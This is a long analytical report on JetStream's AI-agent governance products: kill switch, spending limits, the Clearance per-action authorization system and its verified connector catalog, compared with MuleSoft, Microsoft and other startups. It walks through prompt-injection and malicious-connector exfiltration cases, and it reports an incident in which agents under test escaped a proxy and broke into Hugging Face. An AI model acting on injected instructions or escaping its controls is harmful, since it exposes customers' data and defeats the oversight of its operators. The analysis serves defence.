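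A thief rather than a runaway agent ran up this bill, so the case is better evidence for spending limits than for a kill switch. The charges averaged about $1,715 an hour, so a hard limit of $500 a month, almost three times the firm's normal spending, would have stopped the thief in about 18 minutes. An alert offers much weaker protection. TechRadar describes a developer who cancelled a stolen key within minutes of a billing alert, but Google's billing system was running behind, and the charges had already reached $15,400.

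Larger organizations have lost more. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* that thieves spent the $600,000 over three weeks, using a key belonging to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a criminal trade in stolen AI access that has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. Citing Google's figures, David (2026) reports in *LLMjacking* that some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and some as much as $1 million in total.

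JetStream's limits would not apply to a thief who has the real key, because the thief can send requests straight to the provider. The vault is the more important protection against this, but it works only if the company cancels its old keys after moving its agents to virtual ones. Otherwise, a copy of an old key on a former employee's laptop would still work.

JetStream has described three different responses to an agent that exceeds its budget. In the March Blueprints paper, JetStream says its platform flags the overrun and alerts the owner. *The AI Budget Black Box* (June 2026) describes limits "enforced at the moment of use" and says the platform blocks unusual spending as it happens. In the kill-switch paper, the owner disables the agent by hand. JetStream may have added automatic blocking after March and kept the switch as a manual backup, but a buyer should ask, because only automatic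 blocking would stop an overrun when the owner is unavailable.

Customers evidently want some version of this. Phipps told Alspach that every customer uses JetStream's cost controls, though none runs the platform only for them.

### A budget for the support agent

JetStream's budget paper gives enough detail for a rough calculation. At $3 per million tokens of input, a call that sends 50,000 tokens costs $0.15. An agent can reach that size by its twentieth step, because it sends the whole history of the task each time. If every step adds 2,500 tokens, the first call costs $0.0075, the second twice as much, and so on. The input cost of n calls is then:

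$0.0075 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = $0.00375 × n(n + 1)

| Ticket | Calls to the model | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple refund | 4 | $0.075 |
| Complicated complaint | 20 | $1.58 |
| Very long investigation | 50 | $9.56 |

The model's output would cost extra. The last ticket takes 12.5 times as many calls as the first but costs over 100 times as much, so limiting the number of tickets would be a poor way to control spending.

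If the agent handles 400 simple refunds a day for a total of $30, the manager might set a daily limit of $60. Suppose the agent then gets stuck on one ticket on a quiet Saturday and calls the model every ten seconds. Its software cuts the history off at 200,000 tokens, so no call costs more than $0.60. The agent would reach the limit after about 140 calls, or 23 minutes. Without a limit, it would spend more than $10,000 in 48 hours.

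On a weekday, the same limit would also stop the agent from answering everyone else. A limit of $1 per ticket would work better, because it would end the loop after 15 calls without affecting other tickets. JetStream describes budgets for each identity and Blueprint, but doesn't mention one for each task.

A limit also blocks useful work along with waste. JetStream's budget paper cites Uber as a cautionary tale because it spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months as a coding tool spread to 84% of its engineers. By JetStream's account, the tool "worked exactly as designed". A hard limit would have kept Uber within budget by taking the tool away from engineers who were using it, and someone would still have had to decide whether their work was worth the money.

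### What the switch can't stop

Disabling an agent blocks only actions that need a JetStream entitlement, and only from the next request onwards. JetStream Security overstates this when it writes that a disabled agent "can no longer act anywhere".

An action already under way may continue after an administrator turns the agent off. If the support agent has just instructed the mail system to send an apology to 10,000 customers, the mail system has the whole list and can finish without the agent, so somebody would have to cancel the job there. Stopping the agent halfway through a task can also cause problems. If the agent has issued a refund but not recorded it on the ticket, it might pay the customer a second time when an administrator turns it back on.

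JetStream describes the kill switch as reversible, meaning only that an administrator can restart the agent. The switch can't recall an email the agent has already sent. If that email contained a customer's record, the log might show who received it, so that the company can warn the customer.

The agent may also hold other credentials. For example, the developer might have left the original database password in a settings file after testing, and the agent's software might try it whenever the virtual key fails. The agent could then keep reading the customer table, though it would need another route to a model to decide what to do next. An open connection can also keep working after the key is revoked, because some systems check a password only at login.

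The kill switch may not affect an agent whose traffic bypasses the gateway. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* describes teams that run agents on an Amazon service without registering them with the company's identity system, so the agents bypass its access policies and have no accountable owner. JetStream has acknowledged that the traffic of many agents on cloud and office platforms can't pass through its gateway. An administrator may have to disable those agents on the platforms, and JetStream hasn't explained whether its switch can do this. Clearance has the same limitation because it also checks requests at the gateway.

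An agent run by another organization is even harder to stop. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* points out that systems for managing agents' identities generally assume that one organization issues the identity and can see everything the agent does. JetStream's press release cites the July 2026 incident, covered in DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), in which an OpenAI agent under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A company in Hugging Face's position can't revoke an entitlement it didn't issue, so it can only block the agent from its own systems and ask the operator to turn it off.

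A buyer could test most of these cases in an afternoon. An engineer would give a harmless agent a long job and a spare password, click the kill switch, and then check the logs of every connected system for any later activity.

### MuleSoft's switch

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that makes software for connecting business systems, also offers a kill switch. It can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole tenant, meaning everything in one customer's account. JetStream says its own switch can stop one agent, many agents or the entire platform.

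The smaller stops would be useful for the support agent. If it is handling 30 tickets and only one contains hidden instructions, stopping that session would leave the other 29 customers unaffected. With JetStream's switch, all 30 would have to wait. But stopping the session is the wrong choice if the fault is in the agent itself, and an engineer may need time to find out whether the ticket or the agent is at fault.

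MuleSoft says that its switch blocks a stopped agent at all of its model proxies, the servers that pass requests to models, and that neighboring agents also refuse the stopped agent's requests. That would prevent a disabled agent from getting another agent to do its work, a possibility that JetStream's white paper doesn't discuss. MuleSoft also records each stop in a hash-chained log, where each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.

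MuleSoft says a "Restore" command returns the agent to its exact state before the stop "without manual data repair". That can't be true of everything the agent has touched, because restoring the agent doesn't cancel a refund it paid by mistake. MuleSoft's advice to practice on an agent that isn't doing real work is better, since a company would then find such problems before an emergency.

MuleSoft claims that its kill switch works even if the agent tries to evade it, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Axios also notes that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop an AI system designed to evade them. Neither company has published a test of its switch against an agent trying to evade it.

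### The proposed US law

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, has a similar name but a very different subject. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would make the largest AI companies maintain the ability to shut down their own systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident.

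The bill would cover a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Serious incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown and unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Events during structured testing don't count. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

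A bank that uses JetStream to control a support agent would almost certainly fall outside these rules, and buying JetStream's kill switch wouldn't bring an AI developer into compliance. JetStream's customers can cut off one agent's access to a model, but the model keeps running for everyone else. A full shutdown order would stop the model and every agent that depends on it.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that he wanted the bill passed by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

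### What the EU AI Act requires

According to JetStream's white paper, the EU AI Act "now requires" that people be able to stop high-risk systems safely. JetStream describes the rule correctly but gets the date wrong.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room for argument about what a particular system needs.

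This rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it. Amendments in force since July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 14 is in section 2. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change the wording of Article 14. The duty was therefore not in effect when JetStream released its switch, and companies still have about a year before the first deadline.

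Many business agents will never fall under the stand-alone high-risk category, which covers certain uses of AI in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that screens job applicants could well be high-risk, but one that answers questions about refunds probably isn't. JetStream's white paper also cites the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, but both are voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes them binding.

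For systems that do qualify, a switch like JetStream's could provide part of the required oversight, because Article 14 allows the organization using the system to put some oversight measures in place. But revoking an agent's access doesn't guarantee a safe state. If an agent at a waterworks has closed one valve and is about to open another, cutting it off then could be more dangerous than letting it finish. The engineers who build such a system have to decide what the valves do when the agent loses access, and test that before anyone needs the switch.

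## Deciding whether each action may run

A kill switch helps only after somebody has noticed that an agent is doing harm. On September 2, 2026, JetStream announced Clearance, which checks each request at the gateway and blocks bad ones before they run. If it works, it will stop the support agent's email to a stranger even when nobody is watching.

JetStream Security said Clearance would become generally available in the fall. The company doesn't appear to have announced the release by early December, so outsiders know the product mainly from JetStream's own descriptions and a trade-show demonstration.

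### What a gateway already does

When the support agent calls a model or a tool, the gateway checks its key, passes the request on and logs it. The gateway may also reuse a stored answer to a repeated question or refuse an agent that sends too many requests a minute. JetStream Security calls this work necessary but says gateways are now a commodity because five well-known companies launched their own within three months.

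JetStream argues that none of this work involves judging the request itself, and that a valid key doesn't establish a valid reason for the request. Suppose hidden instructions in a ticket make the support agent email a customer's record to a stranger. The agent's key is valid, it uses the mail tool all day, and its request rate is normal. The gateway forwards the request and logs it accurately, but by then the email has been sent.

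That is a fair criticism of a basic gateway. Rajamani went further in the Clearance announcement, saying customers want to know whether an agent should have sent a request at all and that "until now nothing in their stack could answer that". JetStream's own gateway should already have answered part of that question. *JetStream Announces Verified MCP Governance Layer for Enterprise AI Agents*, published before an August conference, said AI Hub provided authorization, policy enforcement and content inspection before and after each call. Other vendors sell similar checks. HashiCorp says its Vault software evaluates an agent's authorization for each request and, by default, rejects requests that lack the necessary details. Clearance's main addition seems to be judging a request partly by the ones before it.

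### Zero Trust, from applications to actions

Many companies used to trust any computer inside their network, so an intruder who got past the firewall could reach nearly everything. John Kindervag developed an alternative called Zero Trust, which NIST later codified. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) gives the Zero Trust principle as "never trust, always verify," meaning that a company trusts no user or system by default, wherever it is on the network.

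A Zero Trust system might check whether this person on this laptop may open the payroll database. JetStream Security argues that such checks assume that the user is human, that the user works at human speed, and that trust can be decided application by application. Agents break all three assumptions, but the last matters most for the support agent. It has a good reason to use the mail system, so it will always pass a check on whether it may use that application. The harm depends on what it sends and to whom, so the company has to check each message.

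The Cloud Security Alliance extends Zero Trust differently, with a framework in which an agent earns autonomy through four levels, from "Intern", which can only read, to "Principal", which acts alone within its area. A support agent that drafts refunds for a person to approve would be at the second level. To reach the third, where it could issue refunds within limits, it would have to spend at least four weeks at the second level, have reviewers accept more than 95% of its recommendations, and pass other tests. The two approaches are compatible, because a promoted agent still needs limits on each action, and the framework includes a maximum impact per action. But an agent whose reviewer accepts everything without reading it would be promoted sooner than one whose reviewer checks carefully.

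### Guardrails, detection and authorization

Vendors use these words loosely, and one product may do all three jobs. Suppose the support agent is about to email a customer's card number to an outside address.

A guardrail inspects the text. It might detect and remove the card number, or detect something in the ticket that looks like an attack. One guardrail at the gateway can protect every agent, which Hui argues is much cheaper than adding one to each agent. But a guardrail can't determine from the text whether anybody approved the email.

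A detection system looks for signs of trouble in what agents do, and may raise an alert when, for example, an agent writes to an address for the first time. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, recommends linking a suspected prompt injection to any sensitive data that a tool returned and to the agent's later actions, so that analysts see a pattern rather than three unrelated events. A detector can be wrong fairly often and still be useful if a person checks its alerts.

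An authorization system applies a rule about what the agent may do. If the approved design lets the support agent email only the address on the customer's record, the system refuses an email to any other address, however harmless it looks. OpenAI advises that such controls must keep working "when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

JetStream presents Clearance as authorization, but its main example is partly detection. The company says that adding an outside blind copy to an email has a "high correlation to data exfiltration", meaning the theft of data. That is a reason for suspicion, but some of these emails will be harmless. If Clearance blocks a harmless one, the customer doesn't get her email, whereas a false alarm from a detector would only waste five minutes of an analyst's time.

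### A Clearance decision, step by step

JetStream lists what Clearance considers for each request. When the support agent asks to send its refund email, the checks would go roughly like this:

1. Requester. The virtual key shows that the request comes from the support agent, perhaps on behalf of a clerk.
2. Blueprint. Clearance finds the approved design that covers this agent.
3. Tool. The Blueprint includes the mail connector's "send" tool, so the request passes. A call to the finance department's server would fail here.
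4. Parameters. These are the details of the call, such as the recipient, copies, text and attachments. JetStream says its policies apply "down to the individual parameter", so a rule could require the recipient to match the customer's record.
5. Earlier steps. Clearance considers the request together with what the agent has already done.

If the request passes, the gateway sends it on. JetStream doesn't say what order these checks run in, though doing the quick ones first would make sense.

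The first four are mostly lookups, which ordinary software can do in milliseconds and almost without error. The fifth would require a "reasoning engine" to reason, and JetStream hasn't published how it does so. Clearance might use fixed rules, a statistical model of past runs, or a language model that assesses the sequence. Fixed rules would be predictable but crude, while a language model could take account of context but might produce different results for the same sequence.

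JetStream also hasn't described what the agent receives after a refusal. Usually the software adds an error message to the model's input, and the model chooses another step. It might tell the customer that a person will reply, or retry the same call 50 times.

The company says Clearance works at MCP tool calls, where it considers the risk greatest. For agents whose traffic bypasses the gateway, JetStream says it raises an alert and uses the platform's interfaces to revoke access or stop further work. These steps come too late to stop the first bad email an agent sends, though they may prevent another.

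### Reading without deleting

An MCP server usually offers several tools, and an agent rarely needs all of them. JetStream's example is a server whose read tool a team enables and whose delete tool it blocks. For the support agent, a fuller policy for the customer-records server might look like this:

| Tool | Policy for the support agent | What the gateway has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Read record | Allowed, without payment details | Tool and requested fields |
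| Add note | Allowed | Tool |
| Change address | Allowed only for the customer who wrote the ticket | Tool and customer number |
| Delete record | Blocked | Tool |

If hidden instructions in a ticket lead the model to try to delete a record, the gateway blocks the call. This kind of rule works without detecting that the ticket is an attack, which is its main advantage over a guardrail.

JetStream says the agent therefore "never holds a permission it was never meant to have". That is true at the gateway, but the MCP server's own database account may still have permission to delete records. Another program that reaches the server directly could then use that permission. If no agent needs to delete records, the company should remove the permission from the database account as well.

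Tool-level policy also depends on how the connector's developers divided up its functions. Some connectors have a single tool that runs any database query, so it can read a record or delete it. The team would then have to check the content of every query or find a connector with narrower tools.

### Why sequences matter

JetStream's blind-copy example has three steps:

| Step | Request | Judged alone |
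|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the customer's record | Normal |
| 2 | Prepare an attachment | Normal |
| 3 | Email the customer, with a blind copy to an outside address | An approved tool, with an unusual recipient |

A blind copy, or bcc, goes to someone whose address the other recipients can't see, so the customer would get her email and notice nothing. An outside copy would hardly matter if the agent had only told her that the office closes at six, but after the first two steps, the copy may give a stranger her record. JetStream says Clearance evaluates the sequence and stops the email.

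A simple rule against outside blind copies would also have stopped it, without considering the first two steps. Sequences matter more when the last call is sometimes acceptable. Suppose the support agent may send attachments to a parcel company to trace lost deliveries. An attachment made from a shipping label is fine, but one made from the customer table is not. Both calls use the same tool and recipient, but they differ in what the agent read earlier.

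Nobody could list all the bad sequences by hand. An agent with 20 tools has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible sequences of three calls and over ten trillion sequences of ten, before counting the different parameters each call can take.

But one general rule can cover many sequences. Suppose one of the 20 tools reads customer records and another sends email. In 58 of the 8,000 sequences, the agent reads a record and later sends an email. The rule "after reading a customer's record, write only to that customer" covers all 58, and longer sequences too. To apply it, the software only has to store whose record the agent has read. A company could cover much of what it needs with a dozen rules like this, and could explain each refusal to the employee whose work was interrupted.

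### Research on permission policies

Software can also learn the permitted sequences. According to OwnYourAI's summary, a research system called PRAETOR turns records of normal runs into a finite automaton, which is a map of states and the permitted moves between them. PRAETOR also sets limits on call parameters. Once the support agent has opened a customer's record, the map might permit an email to that customer but not to anyone else. PRAETOR blocks any call that isn't on the map, even a harmless one. Its weakness should be the opposite of the hand-written rule's, since it would block a legitimate step that never occurred in the records.

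*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, presents a stricter system called CaMeL, which derives the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. CaMeL then tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before each tool call. An email that the agent reads can supply data, but it can't add steps to the plan. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

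That tradeoff seems reasonable for a bank, but CaMeL is designed for users the company trusts, and the support agent takes requests from strangers. The company would have to write the plans itself, perhaps one for refunds and another for lost parcels, and send all other requests to a person.

### A blind copy that somebody wants

Suppose the company pays an outside firm to archive its correspondence and sends that firm a blind copy of every refund email. These emails involve the same three steps as JetStream's example. If Clearance blocked emails solely because they resembled theft, it would block all 400 of the day's refund emails.

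The support manager can easily fix this case by adding the archive's address to the Blueprint. A one-time request is harder to handle, such as when a clerk asks the agent to blind-copy the company's outside lawyer on a reply to a customer who has threatened to sue. The Blueprint doesn't list the lawyer, and the email doesn't show whether the clerk or a hidden instruction chose the address. A colleague could find out by asking the clerk.

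JetStream Security's *Treat Your AI Agent Like an Attacker* recommends sorting actions into three groups. Routine actions run without review, and risky but legitimate ones wait until a named person approves them. The most dangerous, such as mass outbound email or deleting live data, never run from inside an agent's task. The lawyer's copy would need approval. The announcement mentions only allowing and denying requests, so it isn't clear that Clearance can hold one while somebody decides.

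JetStream also explains why people are bad at approving actions all day. In a 1998 study conducted with researchers at NASA Ames, commercial pilots in a simulator received a false engine-fire alert. All of them shut down the engine, although no other instrument showed a fire, and 67% later remembered a second sign of fire that had never appeared. In a later experiment, students who knew they would have to justify their decisions made fewer such errors. JetStream concludes that approvals should be rare, come with evidence that the reviewer can check, and carry the reviewer's name.

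If 90% of actions are routine, as JetStream estimates, human approvals would still be common. A support agent that handles 400 refunds a day, with three tool calls each, makes 1,200 calls. Sending 10% of them to a person would mean 120 approvals a day for that one agent, or four hours of work at two minutes each. Reducing this to about one approval a day would require 99.9% of the calls to run without review.

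### When the connector adds the copy

JetStream's blind-copy example resembles the real case of postmark-mcp, an email connector that began copying messages to an attacker in September 2025, but Clearance would probably have missed that attack.

Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that a developer copied the code of a genuine connector for the email service Postmark, altered it, and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. According to The Stack, Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and had not yet put its own connector on npm.

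Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were together leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, though it calls this a guess. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organization that sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

The Postmark-MCP package seems to have turned malicious within days of its first upload, though Koi also warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. Koi published its findings on September 25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. If those dates are right, the 15 clean versions came out over about two days, and a company that waited a month before adopting any new connector would have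 avoided the attack.

With this connector installed, the support agent would ask it to send a refund email to one customer, with no blind copy. Clearance would examine the request at the gateway and find nothing wrong. The connector would then add the hidden recipient and truthfully report that it had sent the email. A firewall probably wouldn't have helped either, because the copy went out through the same email service as the original.

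JetStream's Verified MCP catalog is meant as a defense, with each connector checked before any agent uses it. JetStream Security says the catalog has more than 100 verified images, which are ready-to-run packaged copies of connectors. The company scans each connector's code to follow where data goes, fixes the problems it finds, and attaches a cryptographic attestation. If somebody changes the package later, the attestation no longer matches.

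A scan that tracks where data goes should detect a connector that sends every email to the same fixed address. Koi's software flagged the change, so automated detection is possible. JetStream says it looks for risks including leaked credentials, hidden Unicode characters and disguised malware, but the line in postmark-mcp wasn't disguised. JetStream has also published no test of how many malicious connectors its scan catches. The attestation shows that a connector is the one JetStream checked, but not how well JetStream checked it.

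Coverage is limited too. JetStream says companies draw on directories of thousands of third-party servers, so a hundred or so images will include many popular connectors but not the one a renewals analyst found on Reddit. Every new version also needs another scan, so customers may have to wait for an urgent security fix while JetStream checks it.

Some protections take almost no effort. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* recommends disabling automatic tool updates and requiring approval for each upgrade. A company that had kept its connector at version 1.0.15 would have continued sending email normally, with no hidden recipient.

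### Delays and wrongly blocked work

JetStream hasn't published Clearance's error rates or the delay it adds to each tool call, so buyers can only estimate them. If each check took 50 milliseconds, a refund with three calls would take 0.15 seconds longer, too little to notice. If a language model made each check in two seconds, the refund would take six seconds longer, and a complaint with 20 calls would take 40 seconds longer. These delays would be acceptable for email but annoying in a live chat.

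A language model would also need to read the history for each check. At $3 per million tokens, 1,200 checks of 5,000 tokens each would cost $18 a day. The support agent costs about $30 a day to handle 400 simple refunds, so the checks would raise that cost by 60%.

Wrongly blocked work could cost more than either. If Clearance mistakenly refused 1% of calls, and the mistakes were independent, about 3% of the three-call refunds would run into at least one refusal:

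1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03

That is 12 customers a day. For complaints with 20 calls, the share would be 18%. Long tasks, which save people the most work, would be worst affected.

A refusal halfway through a task can lead to a double refund, as the kill switch can. JetStream could reduce such errors by letting customers run Clearance in a trial mode, where it records the actions it would have refused but lets them run. The announcement doesn't mention a trial mode, but a buyer should ask for one, since a month of those records would show the error rate on the buyer's own work.

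### The gateway as a target

Putting every check in one place makes that place more valuable to attackers. Anand, JetStream's technology chief, makes this point about a competitor in *The LiteLLM Breach Is a Warning. The Real Question Is Architectural*, which calls the gateway layer "the single richest target" in a company's AI systems because it holds the keys to AI providers and routes every model call.

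On March 24, 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. These versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes, while Anand says about three hours. LiteLLM told users to check any installation made during a window of more than five hours. Its official packaged gateway was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components, a precaution that would also have worked against postmark-mcp.

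An over-broad account, like the one for the support agent's database, was a problem again on October 21, this time at LiteLLM, which makes software for controlling access. According to Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, someone at LiteLLM had accidentally published a key to an experimental platform for AI agents in May. The team identified the key as needing revocation but never revoked it. The platform held a token with the powers of the organization's owner, although its agents only needed to propose changes to code. An attacker who found the key could therefore take over LiteLLM's code repositories and publish another malicious version.

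LiteLLM also had at least six known security flaws in 2026, two of which are on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited, according to Tetrate's *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026). Tetrate sells a competing gateway but concedes that any gateway can have such bugs, "including ours".

Anand answers that JetStream custom-built its gateway for large companies. That would have protected its customers from a malicious version of LiteLLM. But custom software also contains other people's code and needs a secure release process, and Anand gives no details of JetStream's process. He also advises companies to build critical components from source and control how updates reach them, which is good advice for JetStream's customers too.

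In its August article, JetStream Security blames missing "granular access control" for the July incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. But JetStream also says the models first escaped through a flaw in the proxy server that was their only permitted connection to the outside. A gateway is also a proxy server, so finer rules would help only if the server enforcing them was secure.

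An attacker who controlled JetStream's gateway could steal keys and also decide which actions may run. Clearance therefore works best as a second check on top of narrow permissions in the connected systems. If the support agent's database account can't open payment details, an attacker who takes over the gateway can't use that account to open them.

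## Customers, certification and competitors

JetStream's investors will probably do well only if large companies want one system to govern agents from many suppliers, Microsoft and the other big platforms don't provide a good enough one, and JetStream can beat the other startups trying to build one. So far, much of the evidence comes from people who gain if JetStream succeeds.

### Sales so far

JetStream relies heavily on resellers, which advise companies on technology and earn money when those companies buy it. One reseller, GuidePoint Security in Virginia, had closed multiple deals with JetStream by October and was working with it in most regions of the US, according to Alspach. GuidePoint's chief business officer, Mark Thornberry, said JetStream has as good a chance of becoming the next great security company as any company he has come across this year.

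GuidePoint is the best outside source on JetStream's sales because it sees many competing products and would upset its clients by selling them a bad one. But it profits from each sale. "Multiple deals" could mean a few small contracts, and Thornberry didn't say who the buyers were or how well the software works for them.

Rajamani told Alspach that, with partners' help, JetStream can "close very large deals with Fortune 500 accounts". He said he had never seen such an early product catch on like this, and that it usually takes a year or two to get resellers excited. He has worked at two successful security companies, so he has a basis for comparison. But demand for AI security was unusually strong in 2026, so even a mediocre product might have sold well.

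Phipps's remark that every customer uses the cost controls may be more informative. He said customers and partners prompted the idea by asking whether JetStream could also control spending. GuidePoint's engineers singled out these features too. This interest in cost controls fits the UBS finding about unclear returns. Some customers may value the savings as much as the trust JetStream creates.

JetStream doesn't appear to have named any company that uses its software, and no independent laboratory seems to have published a test of it. Security customers often prefer to stay anonymous because they don't want attackers to know which products protect them. But figures from one named customer on how many harmful actions JetStream stopped, and how many legitimate ones it blocked, would be better evidence that the software works than any number of unnamed Fortune 500 accounts.

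The only public price for JetStream's platform is a low $1,200 a month, or $14,400 a year, which appeared in May 2026 in *JetStream Enterprise AI Visibility & Governance Platform*, a listing in AWS's online software store. At that price, JetStream would need 209 customers to reach $3 million in annual recurring revenue, the level that DataTribe associates with a strong Series A. At an average of $200,000 a year per customer, it would need only 15. Large companies usually negotiate their own prices, so the listed price is probably a poor guide to what they pay.

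The listing also had no customer reviews. That isn't very damaging for a product launched two months earlier, particularly if most buyers go through a reseller and never visit the page.

### Whether companies want one layer for many suppliers

The support agent might run on Amazon's cloud, use a model from OpenAI, read customer records in Salesforce and send email through Microsoft. Each supplier can show only what happened in its own system, and a Blueprint is meant to combine the information from all four.

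The number of suppliers is growing as well. According to SiliconANGLE's *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer* (2026), the research firm Gartner found that 5% of business applications had agent features at the end of 2025 and expected more than 40% to have them by the end of 2026. If that forecast is right, a company with 200 applications would go from about 10 with agent features to more than 80, and few security teams would want to learn a separate control panel for each.

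That growth helps JetStream find customers but makes its product harder to build, because many of these agents bypass its gateway. When they do, JetStream can see and stop only what the agent's supplier allows.

Some suppliers do open their systems to outside governance tools. Harmonic Security, a startup that checks what employees send to AI tools, collects activity logs through an interface Anthropic provides for its Claude models. Riley (2026), in *Harmonic Security raises $50M to govern how employees use AI tools*, reports that customers on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan can also give Harmonic the content of their conversations. Cisco lists Harmonic among the tools that work with its own agent-building software. An outside company can therefore see activity on several platforms, at least for now.

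Stopping an action is harder than reading a log. To block an email before it is sent, JetStream needs the supplier to let it refuse the request. The supplier can also change its interface, charge for it or give its own governance product better access.

Harmonic's customer numbers are better evidence of demand than anything JetStream has published. Riley reports that more than 100 companies use Harmonic's software, covering millions of employees. The figures come from Harmonic, and its product mostly governs how people use AI rather than what agents do on their own. Still, the figures suggest that many businesses will pay an outside company to oversee AI from several suppliers.

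A company that runs nearly all its agents on Microsoft's software could reasonably use Microsoft's controls instead of JetStream's and accept that they don't cover the rest. Others might build their own system. Rajamani told Alspach that many businesses have been trying to assemble what JetStream offers from various tools and open-source components. He meant this as a sign of demand, and it is, but JetStream also has to be better than what a customer's engineers have already partly built.

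### Whether the large platforms will provide it

Products that govern agents differ mainly in where they sit, because that determines what they can see and stop.

| Where the product sits | Examples | What it sees best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud or model platform | Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Agents on its own platform | Agents on rival platforms |
| Laptops and networks | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Unapproved AI tools on staff computers | Agents on a supplier's servers |
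| Gateway | JetStream, LiteLLM, MuleSoft | Requests to models and tools | Agents that bypass the gateway |
| Beside the agent's own software | Rein | Prompts, calls and database access | Agents the company can't modify |
| Where data is stored | Sentra | Which agents can reach which records | Harm that doesn't involve the data |

Most of these companies are expanding beyond one row. JetStream also collects records from cloud services and laptops, and CrowdStrike, its investor and partner, connects its software to gateways.

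Microsoft is probably JetStream's most dangerous competitor. In November 2025 it announced Agent 365, which it described as a control plane for agents. The product keeps a registry of a company's agents, limits what they can access and shows how they connect to people and data. Microsoft said it would also cover agents that customers build with other companies' tools. In February 2026 OpenAI announced Frontier, a platform for managing businesses' agents that gives each one an identity and explicit permissions. As described, both products overlap heavily with JetStream's Manifest, Blueprints and entitlements.

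A platform owner such as Microsoft has two large advantages over a startup. It can stop an agent inside its own system, even if the agent never uses a gateway, and it already has a contract with the customer. Suppose JetStream's software caught 95 of every 100 bad actions and Microsoft's caught 80. A head of security might still choose Microsoft's if it came with software the company already buys, because a new supplier means months of legal review and another system that attackers could break into.

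Part of the case for an independent company is that a model provider earns more when its customers use more tokens, so it has little reason to send their work to a cheaper rival. JetStream promotes this kind of routing, and says that sending some of a coding team's requests to cheaper open models can cut the team's AI bill by more than half. Cloud companies have less of a conflict because they sell access to many models, but they also earn money from usage.

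Wiz, whose chief executive invested in JetStream, is also the best precedent for an independent security layer. It built a very large business by securing customers' systems on several competing clouds. Each cloud company sold its own security tools, but those tools didn't give customers the single view they wanted. But Wiz ended up belonging to a platform after Google agreed in 2025 to buy it for $32 billion.

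Security vendors sell to the same departments as JetStream. Palo Alto Networks already markets controls for AI applications on employees' laptops, and both it and CrowdStrike can add agent governance to software already on a customer's machines. Gateway makers are a smaller threat on their own. JetStream calls basic gateways a commodity, and a company that is happy with one may see no reason to replace it with JetStream's.

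### How JetStream compares with other startups

JetStream's closest competitor may be Neo Security, which launched in July with $100 million, nearly three times JetStream's funding, from a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and Bessemer Venture Partners. SiliconANGLE describes Neo's product as an inventory of agents, with controls on what they may do and a way to attribute their actions. Neo's founders and engineers also came from SentinelOne, as well as Wiz and Palo Alto Networks, so the experience that Redpoint praised in JetStream's founders is not unique to them.

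Pluto Security appears even more similar to JetStream. The Jerusalem Post's *Cybersecurity company Pluto Security raises $34 million* reports that it too began in 2025, has about 40 employees and emerged with a $34 million round, though it had already raised $8 million. Pluto combines information from laptops with analysis of what agents are doing, and can block a single dangerous action while leaving the tool running.

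Other startups compete with individual parts of JetStream's platform. Rein Security learns each agent's normal behavior, much as JetStream's drift detection does, but it uses a small program that runs beside the agent's software and analyzes its prompts, calls and database access (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*). The program would catch the support agent using an old database password to bypass the gateway. However, a company can't install it beside an agent that runs on a supplier's servers. Arcjet also launched software in September to track and control agents in production (Riley, 2026, *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production*).

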